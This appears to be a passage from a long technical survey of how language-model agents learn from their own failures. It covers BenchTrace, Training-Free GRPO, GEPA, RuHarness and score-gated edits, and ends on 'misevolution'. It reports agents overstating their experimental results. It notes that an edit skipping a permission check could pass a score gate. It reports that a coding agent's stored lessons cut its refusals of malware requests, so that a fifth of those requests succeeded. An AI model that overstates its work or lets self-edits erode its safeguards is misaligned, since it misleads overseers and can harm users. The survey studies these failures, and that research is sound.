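BenchTrace also tests whether an agent avoids a mistake after seeing an example of it. The test works as follows:

1. The agent processes a recorded episode that contains a certain type of failure, such as repeating an action after the game has rejected it.
2. It may then process other episodes that don't contain this type of failure.
3. The program places it in a test episode, just before a failure of the same type originally happened, and lets it play on.

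The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of test cases in which the agent doesn't make the mistake. For an error at a single step, the program checks whether any of the agent's later actions produces the same observation as the original error. For a longer failure, such as walking in circles, it checks how closely any stretch of the new episode resembles the old one. A human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 132 sampled cases, and these rules gave the same verdict in 82% of them. That figure excludes another 48 cases on which the annotator and Claude disagreed.

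An agent can succeed often even if it rarely avoids mistakes. On grid navigation, a memory system called ReMem succeeded in 33.5% of episodes, far more than any other method, but had the lowest avoidance rate (14.6%). An agent can repeat an error and recover from it, or avoid it and make a worse one.

To see whether good reflection leads agents to avoid a mistake, Huang, Cheng and colleagues sorted the single-step error cases by how well the model had answered the three questions about the original failure. Agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases where the model had answered all three correctly, and in 37.3% of the others. But agents avoided the mistake less often when the model had found the right step (34.6%) than when it hadn't (39.6%), if its answer about the cause is ignored.

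The 745 cases with the right step include the 363 in which the cause was right as well. Taking those out gives the rate for the right step with the wrong cause:

(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) / (745 − 363) ≈ 0.21

When the critic found the right step but explained the mistake wrongly, agents avoided the mistake about 21% of the time, much less often than when the critic hadn't found the step at all. This may be because the wrong explanation leads the agent to make a specific but useless change at that step. The date agent, for example, switches libraries but still reads the month first.

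These are correlations, and a failure that is easy to explain may also be easy to avoid, whatever the critic writes. The figures also pool six very different tasks. An agent with no memory between episodes avoided 15% of all target failures in ALFWorld and 58% in shopping. If critics also diagnosed shopping errors more reliably, that alone would produce part of the gap. A cleaner experiment would give some agents the correct diagnosis of a failure and others a plausible false one, then compare their behavior.

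Huang, Cheng and colleagues call diagnosis the main bottleneck because it accounts for the largest share of wrong reflections overall. But for single-step errors, localization looks like the bigger obstacle. Of 3,302 cases that passed detection, only 745 passed localization, and about half of those passed diagnosis. The overlap rule causes some of the localization failures, because a model that names two steps when the error is in only one of them scores 0.5 and fails.

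### Lessons that fade and lessons that don't transfer

Reflexion's written lessons made little difference in this test. They changed Qwen3-32B's avoidance rate by between −4 and +7 points across the six tasks, compared with no memory. ReMem, which selects and consolidates what it stores, did better on the text adventures, raising the rate from 30.1% to 43.1%.

Lessons seemed to fade after more episodes. EvoTest, which stores past episodes and also rewrites the agent's prompt, avoided 48.1% of failures in the text adventures when the test came straight after the lesson, but only 16.7% after nine unrelated episodes. The agent without memory also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the later test cases must have been harder, and forgetting can't explain all of EvoTest's drop. Still, EvoTest's lead over that agent shrank from about 25 points to 8. ReMem barely changed, going from 37.0% to 36.4%, so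 its lead grew. These percentages seem to come from few test cases (8.3% and 16.7% match one and two out of twelve), so a few different outcomes could change the ranking.

In those tests, the lesson came from the same episode that the agent later faced. When it came from a different text adventure, all six methods with memory scored below the agent without memory, at least when the test followed immediately. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, avoided the target failure most often (46.2%, compared with 26.7% without memory). But it also made the least progress in the game (17.6%, compared with 23.9% without memory).

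The stored text suggests how this can happen. One reflection on the game *Detective* contains a warning never to enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home, and lists which way to walk from each room. In another game, this is useless at best. The advice in a second *Detective* reflection, to examine any object that a character hands over and to read any documents, is sensible in most adventure games. Carrying lessons over did less harm after the agents had seen more episodes.

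### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both date from 2025, and much stronger models are available by late 2026, so BenchTrace's percentages are not estimates of what the newer models can do. BenchTrace also measured GPT-4.1's avoidance rate on only two of the six tasks. Its rates there were not much higher than Qwen3-32B's, although it scored better on reflection. This is a reason to doubt that a stronger critic will automatically produce an agent that learns more.

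Evidence on later models is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 checked its own work more effectively than DeepSeek-R1. Under the procedure that Tao and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after reviewing its answers, although it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5-mini, which had very little room to improve, fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how agents judge a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent one they had never seen, running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Unlike BenchTrace, the experiment didn't ask the agents to diagnose a failure, but it shows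 that agents can overstate their results even when they have outside evidence from their own experiments.

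## Training-Free GRPO: comparing attempts in words

A critic that reads one failed attempt has to guess which steps mattered. If the agent also solved the same problem on another try, the critic can look for the point where the two attempts diverge. GRPO already collects groups of attempts at the same problem, but it uses only their scores. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent's Youtu Lab, keeps the groups and replaces the numerical advantage with a written one. The method is "training-free" because it updates only the context and leaves the weights unchanged.

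Reflexion's lessons help an agent retry a single task. Training-Free GRPO builds one library of lessons from a set of training problems and puts it in the prompt for new problems.

### From five attempts to a lesson

The library starts out empty. In the maths experiments, each learning step works as follows:

1. The agent attempts every training problem five times, with the current library in its prompt.
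2. A program scores each attempt by comparing its answer with the known one.
3. The program sets aside any problem on which all five attempts succeeded or all five failed.
4. The same model summarises each remaining attempt step by step. It receives the grade and the true answer, and it has to note which lessons the agent used and where the agent went wrong.
5. The model reads the five summaries together, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes changes to the library. Cai and colleagues call the resulting text a *semantic advantage*.
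6. Once it has proposals for the whole batch, the model decides on the final edits. It can add, delete or modify lessons, or keep the library as it is. The published prompt also lets it merge similar lessons.

Step 3 copies GRPO, which gets no training signal when rewards are equal. That seems like a missed opportunity, because this critic has the true answer even when every attempt fails.

The true answer also gives the critic more outside evidence than GRPO uses, since a GRPO update depends only on the reward. To stop lessons from simply recording answers, the prompts instruct the model to write general strategies and keep each lesson within 32 words, but several of the published lessons are longer.

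### One group, worked through

Suppose the agent from the date example makes five attempts, and the library already contains the lesson "When parsing dates, print a row to learn the format."

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the whole column, found 17/04/2026, parsed every row day-first | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Printed one row, parsed month-first | 0 | −0.82 |
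| 3 | Printed five rows, all from the first 12 days of a month, parsed month-first | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Searched the column for a first number above 12, parsed every row day-first | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | Read the whole column, then let a date library guess the format of each row separately | 0 | −0.82 |

GRPO would penalise all of attempt 5, including the sensible decision to read the whole column.

The model might write, "In attempts 1 and 4, I looked for a number that determines the format. In attempt 2, I followed the existing lesson, but one row wasn't enough. In attempt 5, I saw the row that determines the format but didn't apply that format to the other rows." It then changes the lesson to "When parsing dates, search the whole column for a number above 12 before choosing a format, then use that format for every row."

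The text keeps the half of attempt 5 that worked and describes the old lesson as part of the problem. The new lesson would also work on American invoices if the column contains a date after the 12th of the month.

But the text has no magnitude, so a written lesson might be the same whether four of five attempts had passed or only one. GRPO would have given each failure an advantage of −2.0 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

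Comparing five attempts also doesn't rule out coincidence. Suppose there are 30 irrelevant choices, such as whether to write comments, and each attempt makes each choice with a probability of one half. A critic that sees a single failure will find about 15 irrelevant features that could be mistaken for the cause. If it sees three failures and two successes, on average about one of the 30 will appear in every failure and neither success by chance (30 × 1/32). The comparison eliminates most of the irrelevant features, but the critic has to use its own judgement to dismiss any that remain.

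Models don't always manage this. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what happens when a good decision fails by chance. A scripted agent used the more reliable of two tools and hit a temporary error, and a model wrote a lesson about the run. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the lesson and a log of hundreds of earlier runs. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. For the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the results ruled out an effect of ten percentage points or more.

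Changing the writing instruction reduced the rate to 3.1%. The new instruction was the same after successes and failures, and it allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Training-Free GRPO's prompts also allow the model to leave the library unchanged. Nakayashiki didn't test lessons drawn from groups of attempts, which should be less vulnerable to a single unlucky run.

A lesson can also be wrong about its subject. One of the published maths lessons is to line up points that lie on concentric circles to minimise the radius of the circle through them, but no circle passes through three points on a line.

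### What $18 bought

For the main experiment, Cai and colleagues sampled 100 maths problems and ran three learning steps over all of them with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could write and run Python code. Learning took six hours and cost about $18. They then tested the agent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, averaging its score over 32 runs of each problem. The score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. Stronger models have since appeared, so the gains are more informative than the scores themselves.

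AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 5.4 points is about 1.6 extra problems per run. Luck in solving the problems gives the difference between two scores, each averaged over 32 runs, a standard error of at most about two points, so the 2025 gain is probably real and the 2024 gain is less certain. But averaging over these runs doesn't remove the effect of luck in which lessons the learning process produced.

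The 5.4-point gain is also the largest of six on DeepSeek models. Without tools, the same model gained 4.0 points on the 2024 problems and 1.1 on the 2025 ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with tools, gained 2.1 and 1.4 on the same two sets. The six gains average 2.8 points.

Cai and colleagues contrast their $18 with the roughly $10,000 it costs to train ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to use code through weight updates. ReTool scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 49.3% on AIME 2025, well below DeepSeek with its lessons. This supports using a large model with a cheap library, but it doesn't show that written lessons improve a model more than weight training does. DeepSeek scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 before it had any lessons, while ReTool's base model scored 29.6%, so weight training added about 37 points. Cai and colleagues' method added only 4.4 points to Qwen3-32B, a model of the same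 size as ReTool.

The smaller model is also cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues estimate a cost of about $0.02 per problem for DeepSeek with its library and $0.005 for ReTool on fully used hardware. At those prices, ReTool would make up for its training cost after about 665,000 problems. *Youtu-Agent* (2025), a report on the same lab's agent software, recommends weight training where an application needs "significant and lasting" improvement, and Training-Free GRPO as the low-cost option.

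### Where the gain comes from

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method and repeated the AIME test:

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written without any attempts | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Learned without true answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned from one attempt per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Full method | 82.7% | 73.3% |

Lessons the model wrote without attempting any problems didn't help, even though there were as many of them as there were learned lessons. So the gain doesn't come from a longer prompt or from general advice the model could have given at the start.

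Without true answers, the model had to judge the attempts itself, partly by seeing which answer was most common. Cai and colleagues take the 68.9% as a sign that the method is robust. But only 1.0 of the 5.4 points remained, which is too little to distinguish from chance. This fits the earlier findings that models gain little from reviewing their own answers without outside evidence. It's unclear whether the critic needs the true answer itself or only the grades, because this version removed both.

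With one attempt per problem, the 5.4-point gain shrank to 1.4 points. Comparing attempts seems to matter, though this version also had only a fifth as many attempts to learn from. A fairer test would give the single-attempt version five times as many problems.

The remaining ablations, on web search, are much weaker evidence. On the full WebWalkerQA benchmark, whose questions require navigating websites, the method raised DeepSeek's score from 63.2% to 67.8%, but Cai and colleagues used only 51 of the questions for the ablations. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on its first try, and they suggest that the method needs a capable model. But the drop is one question, from 14 correct to 13, and when QwQ-32B had three tries, its score rose by one question. The suggestion may still be right, since a weak model has to write the lessons as well as follow them, but Qwen3-32B did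 benefit on maths.

### How far the comparison with a gradient goes

In gradient ascent on the expected reward J, the update is

θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ)

where the step size α sets how far the weights move. If α is small enough, J rises by about α‖∇J(θ)‖². GRPO has to estimate the gradient from a sample of attempts, so a single update can still make the model worse. But a small step limits the damage, and errors tend to cancel out over many updates.

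Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that a written advantage has no step size. The cap on the number of edits limits how much of the library changes, but not how much the agent's behaviour changes. Replacing "often" with "always" in one lesson could have a large effect or none. An edit may not raise the reward, even on the problems that prompted it.

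Cai and colleagues argue that the frozen model provides stability, much like GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. This claim is informal. GRPO's penalty increases as the new model's output probabilities move further from the reference model's. Frozen weights make every change reversible, because deleting the library restores the original agent, but they don't limit how far a lesson can shift the output while it is in the prompt. For example, the lesson "always answer 0" would change nearly every answer.

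Melcer and colleagues tested the gradient comparison on a related family of methods, which rewrite a model's prompt using written feedback on its answers. If the feedback worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. But when they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrong answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, its accuracy was not significantly lower than with correct keys. Ten passes over the same 30 questions also didn't lead to overfitting, and the model didn't learn the wrong answers. They attribute this to the feedback mostly teaching general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely anything specific to a question.

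One of the best prompts improved accuracy with a false lesson, as happened with Reflexion's desk lamp. It claimed that the logic puzzles always have a definite solution, although the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". The claim came from a critic that wrongly marked one puzzle as having a definite solution. Accuracy still rose because the model had been answering "unknown" too often, and that answer was usually wrong.

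These results don't transfer directly to Training-Free GRPO, where removing the true answers eliminated most of the gain. Running it with wrong answers would be a sharper test. If the library still helped, its lessons would be general habits too, and the explanations of why particular attempts failed would matter less than they appear to.

Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, defend a weaker version of the comparison, which they call "functional, not formal". The critic's diagnosis corresponds to the gradient and the edit to the optimizer step, but a diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory. They reason that if the two kinds of learning have similar problems, remedies from gradient training should also help with text.

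The researchers started from ACE, a method that edits a list of rules after reading one failed attempt at a time, and added one remedy at a time. They tested each version in eight settings, using two small models on app-based coding tasks, web research and ranking chatbot responses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the diagnoses and the edits, so the critique came from a stronger model and was not self-critique.

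Adding groups of attempts, an idea Vassilyev and colleagues credit to Training-Free GRPO, improved on ACE in seven of the eight settings. The median gain was about 1.9 points. The largest was 15.1 points, on the ranking task, where ACE's edits had lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy from 67.2% to 62.7% and adding groups raised it to 77.8%. Removing the groups from a version that combined all the remedies lowered scores in seven settings and left the eighth unchanged. This supports the AIME result, although the groups require extra attempts. They were also the critic's only source of successful attempts, which may have helped as much as the comparison itself.

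The other remedies were less consistent. In gradient training, *momentum* carries part of each update into the next, which smooths out reversals. The textual equivalent, a running record of past edits and the reasons for them, improved on ACE in five settings and did worse in three. Reading several failures before each edit helped in six settings but lowered both scores on web research.

Later edits to the rule lists also often undid earlier progress, and sometimes recovered it. Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 coding tasks over 30 rounds of edits. Each variant with an added remedy solved every task at some point, but no single list solved more than 53. Gradient training can oscillate and forget in similar ways, so the comparison helps in anticipating problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the next edit will help.

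Training-Free GRPO applies its edits without first checking whether the new library works better than the old one. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) adapts the method to questions about when events happened and adds such a check. It keeps the lessons that most improve the score on a separate set of questions.

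## GEPA and RuHarness: critiques propose changes, scores decide

Training-Free GRPO doesn't test its lessons, so a wrong lesson affects every task until a later edit happens to remove it. A safer design is to test each change a critique proposes and keep it only if the agent's score goes up. GEPA applies this *score gate* to prompts, and RuHarness applies it to the whole program around a model.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

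In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues improve systems that call a language model several times, each time with its own prompt. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA needs a set of tasks and a function that scores the system's output. It reserves some of the tasks for choosing between versions of the system (the selection set) and uses the rest to find out what goes wrong. It then repeats these steps:

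1. Pick a version of the system from a pool, which at first holds only the original.
2. Run it on a few tasks. Record what each model call read and wrote, the score, and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler error.
3. Show the record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it unless its score is higher.
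5. Score a version that passes on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

The HotpotQA system uses one prompt to write the second of two search queries. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA added an explanation that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and an instruction to search for what is missing. In the prompt's example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the second query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The example presumably comes from a training question, but the advice applies to much of the dataset.

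### Why the best average is not the only one kept

Suppose GEPA has three prompts for the date agent and scores each one by the share of rows it parses correctly.

| Prompt | Day-first file | Month-first file | Months in words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

For each file, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score. A and C tie on the day-first file, A leads on the month-first file, and B leads on the file with months in words. C never beats A, so GEPA stops using C as a starting point. A has the best score on two files and B on one, so the next rewrite starts from A with probability 2/3 and from B with probability 1/3.

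B has the lowest average, but GEPA keeps it because no other prompt handles months written as words. A rewrite of B might still do that and also handle numeric dates. If the run ended now, GEPA would return A.

On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting whichever prompt had the best average. In one run with that simpler rule, the search found one better prompt and used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

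### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, again with Qwen3 8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
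| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's lead of about six points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks the lead averages less than one point, and GRPO scores clearly higher on AIME. The original HotpotQA prompt gave the model almost no guidance, so any method that can add guidance has an easy gain there. GEPA's critic also receives explanations from the scoring function, which GRPO can't use.

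The paper's headline figure is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts. This comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompt after 678 attempts, but a user can't know at that point that the search is over. Going by the full budgets, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts, which is still a large saving. (GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, but training all the weights gave a similar result.)

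The prompts that Qwen3 8B wrote for itself also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini. This means much of what GEPA found is about the tasks rather than a particular model.

GEPA uses most of its attempts to score prompts on the selection set. Only 79 to 737 attempts per benchmark supplied feedback to the critic before GEPA found its best prompt. Testing a critique therefore takes many more attempts than writing it. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts the number of full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants together outperform the competing methods in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

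### RuHarness: criteria that come and go

A *harness* is the program around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. RuHarness, from *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), has one model act, diagnose its failures and edit its own harness while its weights stay fixed.

In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the benchmark's tests determine which attempts succeed. The model then writes a report on each failure, which must quote the step where progress stopped and name a specific action the agent could have taken instead. General advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count.

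Next, the model compares the reports on failures and successes and turns recurring problems into criteria. Each criterion is one sentence about something visible in the log, such as "Before acting on a guess about its input, the agent checks the guess against the whole file." For every run, the same model acts as a judge and marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. RuHarness doesn't tell the judge whether the run succeeded, though the log may reveal it, because a judge that knew might find fault with a run just because it failed.

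RuHarness then checks whether violations go together with failure. Suppose 20 runs failed and 20 passed. The judge marks the criterion as violated in 12 of the failures and satisfied in 4, and the other way round for the passes. It doesn't apply to the remaining 8 runs. Two of the statistics are

discrimination = 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.50

predictive value = 12/16 − 16/32 = 0.25

The first compares how often failed and successful runs violate the criterion. The second compares the failure rate among runs that violate it (12 of 16) with the rate among all runs the criterion applies to (16 of 32).

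To set a criterion's priority, RuHarness adds its discrimination, its predictive value, half the share of failures that violate it, and half the share that violate no other criterion. It then subtracts half the criterion's overlap with the most similar criterion. If every run violated a criterion, its discrimination and predictive value would both be zero, but it could still score up to 0.5 for covering every failure. RuHarness therefore rejects new criteria that nearly every run violates. It also rejects those that rarely apply or that no failed run violates.

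RuHarness makes an accepted criterion dormant if fewer than 5% of runs violate it for three rounds, and reactivates it if that rate reaches 15%. It retires a criterion whose predictive value stays below 0.10 for three rounds, or one that stays dormant for four.

The model bases its edits on the ten criteria with the highest priority, which is estimated cautiously when there are few runs. It plans up to three changes to the harness, and RuHarness tests them on separate validation tasks. RuHarness adopts the best change only if it raises the average score by more than 0.05. The validation sets have 26 to 98 tasks, so the changed harness has to solve two to five more tasks than the current one.

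Chen, Yan and colleagues tested RuHarness on web research, office work, software repair, programming and mathematics. These are the average success rates on unseen tasks:

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Best rival method | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| RuHarness | 53.7% | 38.0% |
| RuHarness without criteria | 45.8% | not tested |
| RuHarness with its first criteria frozen | 44.4% | not tested |
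| RuHarness using all criteria, not only the top ten | 49.0% | not tested |

RuHarness's gain over the original agent looks real, but its lead over the best rival is less certain. On Qwen, the lead is 15 tasks out of 337. In a repeat of the office-work test with three random seeds, RuHarness averaged 50.0% and the same rival 47.3%, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.1 points.

### Critics that go stale

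Freezing the first set of criteria removed almost the whole gain and did slightly worse than using no criteria. The office-work runs suggest that the frozen criteria became outdated as the agent improved. In the first round, the critic noticed that the agent wrote scripts without running them, so the model added a rule to run them. Later criteria required the agent to find the cause of an error, to check that the output file existed under the right name, and eventually to make that check in code. Once the agent runs every script, the first criterion no longer separates good runs from bad ones. A frozen critic keeps recommending a fix the agent has already adopted and doesn't explain the remaining failures. In these runs, the frozen criteria did cover fewer and fewer of the current failures.

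RuHarness lets its criteria change, but the tests that decide whether to accept an edit stay fixed, which keeps the standard from drifting. In *VERSE* (2026), an optimizer wrote untested lessons into its own harness, which changed how it improved another agent. No later round beat the initial harness on validation.

The frozen version also shows that a gate can accept harmful edits. On programming tasks, it scored 57.0% on unseen tasks, against 65.1% for the original agent, and 76.6% on the tasks it had practised on, against 83.6%. Every edit it adopted must have gained at least three of the 54 validation tasks. Unless chance variation between runs explains both drops, at least one of those edits was harmful.

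### What a gate buys

BenchTrace found that models seldom detect, locate and explain a failure correctly. Each wrong diagnosis can become a bad update unless a gate tests it first, which usually limits the waste to the attempts needed for the test. A helpful rewrite can also pass the gate when the critic is wrong about the cause, as with Reflexion's desk lamp.

Let u be the share of proposals that help, and suppose that helpful and harmful changes are equally large. If the gate accepts helpful changes with probability g and harmful ones with probability b, the agent improves on average only when

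g/b > (1 − u)/u

Suppose only one proposal in five helps and the rest do harm, each changing the score by 3 points. Accepting everything then loses 1.8 points per proposal on average. To gain on average, the gate must be more than four times as likely to accept a helpful change as a harmful one. A gate that accepts 70% of helpful changes and 5% of harmful ones (g = 0.7, b = 0.05) gains 0.3 points per proposal, but with b = 0.2 it loses 0.06.

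A success rate of one in five is realistic for proposed changes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting.

A gate can't make up for an uninformative critique, though. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. When the critic was told whether links worked and whether sources supported the claims, the agent's score on unseen topics rose by 0.075. When the critic got only a total score, the agent's score fell by 0.021. Each figure averages just two runs, and the critic was a stronger model than the agent, so this wasn't self-critique.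 But the result fits the ablations of RuHarness, where the version without criteria kept the gate and gained only 1.6 points over the original agent.

### How luck gets through

Small validation sets make a gate unreliable. RuHarness's smallest set has 26 tasks. If a useless edit has a 10% chance of changing the result on each task, and is equally likely to improve or worsen it, the edit will show a net gain of two or more tasks about 17% of the time. With three such edits in a round, the chance that at least one passes is about 42% if their results are independent.

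Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes the improvement look larger than it is. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final prompt's score on the selection set exceeded its accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points with 16 questions.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a harmful change that was accepted through bad luck. A programming agent got a new instruction that focused it on passing the first example in each problem. Of 40 validation problems, four improved, two got worse and 34 stayed the same, which raised the average score from 60.5% to 64.5%. On 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One problem asked for the fewest and the most days off in a Martian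 year. The new program ignored incomplete weeks when it counted the most days off. This didn't affect the first example, which had no incomplete weeks.

A simple gate accepts any update that raises the agent's score. Over 30 rounds in six settings, an average of 45.6% of the updates that passed this gate failed to improve the agent on test tasks. Gao and colleagues' gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, one task at a time, and accepts the new version once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. It also limits errors across all rounds combined. Of the updates it accepted, 2.8% failed to help.

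Yet the final gains were close, at 24.8 points for the statistical gate and 23.6 for the simple one. One reason may be that the starting agents were easy to improve. On HotpotQA, the initial instructions told the agent to answer with the first title it saw, so even a loose gate could produce a large gain by accepting almost any sensible replacement. Strict gates also reject useful changes, and one of the stricter gates in the comparison accepted no changes at all. Hu and Tang likewise found that none of the stricter rules they tried beat the simple one over whole runs. A larger validation set makes the reported gain more trustworthy, but in their experiments it improved the final agent on only one of two datasets.

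The problem gets worse when the critic can read the tasks the gate uses. In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, an agent used the same 20 HotpotQA questions to propose edits and to test them. After ten rounds, its score on those questions had risen 24.4 points, but its test score had fallen 2.2 points. One accepted edit stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The agent then retrieved this memory for a question about a Korean band's debut album because both contained the word "album", and the memory crowded out the article the agent needed.

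### Smaller gains on unseen tasks

Lumer and colleagues tested their optimized prompts on 500 tasks about topics that were new to GEPA. Over three runs, the average gain was 0.107, half the 0.213 measured on the 24 validation tasks. The gap is more likely due to luck in using a small, noisy test to choose among prompts than to memorisation. Nearly half of the first run's final prompt was a list of training questions and answers, but the validation questions covered different topics from the training questions, and the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the exact questions in the training set.

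*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer to new tasks. It tested Agentic Harness Engineering, RuHarness's closest rival on Qwen. The method edited a harness on 45 command-line tasks, and the best version on 10 others was then tested on 34 more. The average score for three models was 63.2% both before and after the edits. With only 10 validation tasks, the choice between versions was close to random, so the result is stronger evidence against this set-up than against score gates in general.

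RuHarness also compared editing the harness with retrying the task. When both methods could run the tests, five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, and five with successive edited harnesses solved 79.0%. Without tests, the model had to judge its own work and each edit replaced the previous one. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7% in that setting.

Editing the harness did help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could edit its harness as it played, compared with 43.3 when it could only revise its play. It edited the harness for one game at a time, so the edits didn't have to transfer to other games.

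Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) report in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that GEPA raised an agent's score from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks it was tuned on. When they added new tasks, the tuned agent scored 54.5% and the original 56.8%. The percentages match 24 runs in the first comparison and 44 in the second, so the gain was two runs and the shortfall one. The researchers also work for a company with a competing method. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual tasks, which is more informative than the scores.

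Other results are more encouraging. *RRSI* (2026) restricts how feedback from a small set of tasks can steer the edits. Its edited harness improved results on all six unseen test sets by up to 4.3 points, compared with up to 6.0 on the tasks used for editing. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on unseen maths problems. Part of that gain came from writing answers in the format the grader expected.

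### What the score leaves out

A gate can reject a change only for harms that its score measures. The prompt from Lumer and colleagues' first run increased token use by about 32% per query, but the score didn't include token use. The useless answer key could stay for the same reason.

An agent can also score higher while losing the ability to solve some tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), an optimized harness slightly raised the share of text-classification tasks an agent solved in one try on two new datasets. With 64 tries, the agent solved fewer tasks than before on every new dataset. The harness had made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve, but less able to solve harder ones.

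Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to look for prompts that make a model fail. The search found one that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey and dolphins and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instructions instead of a number. The same search can therefore make a model better or worse, depending on what the score rewards. If the score counts only finished tasks, an edit that tells the agent to skip a permission check can pass the gate because it helps the agent finish more tasks.

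## Misevolution: how stored lessons can make an agent worse

Stored lessons can make an agent less safe even when none of them mentions safety. Shao and colleagues call self-improvement *misevolution* when it changes an agent in unintended and harmful ways. They looked for it in agents that learned from ordinary tasks.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

SE-Agent is a coding agent that reviews its own attempts at software problems and draws strategies from them. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 real software issues, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then put the resulting strategies and memories in the model's prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malware, such as viruses and ransomware, in the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memory to 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of harmful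 requests that the agent carried out according to a judge model, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Refusals fell from 159 to 87, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases, the model neither refused nor fully succeeded.

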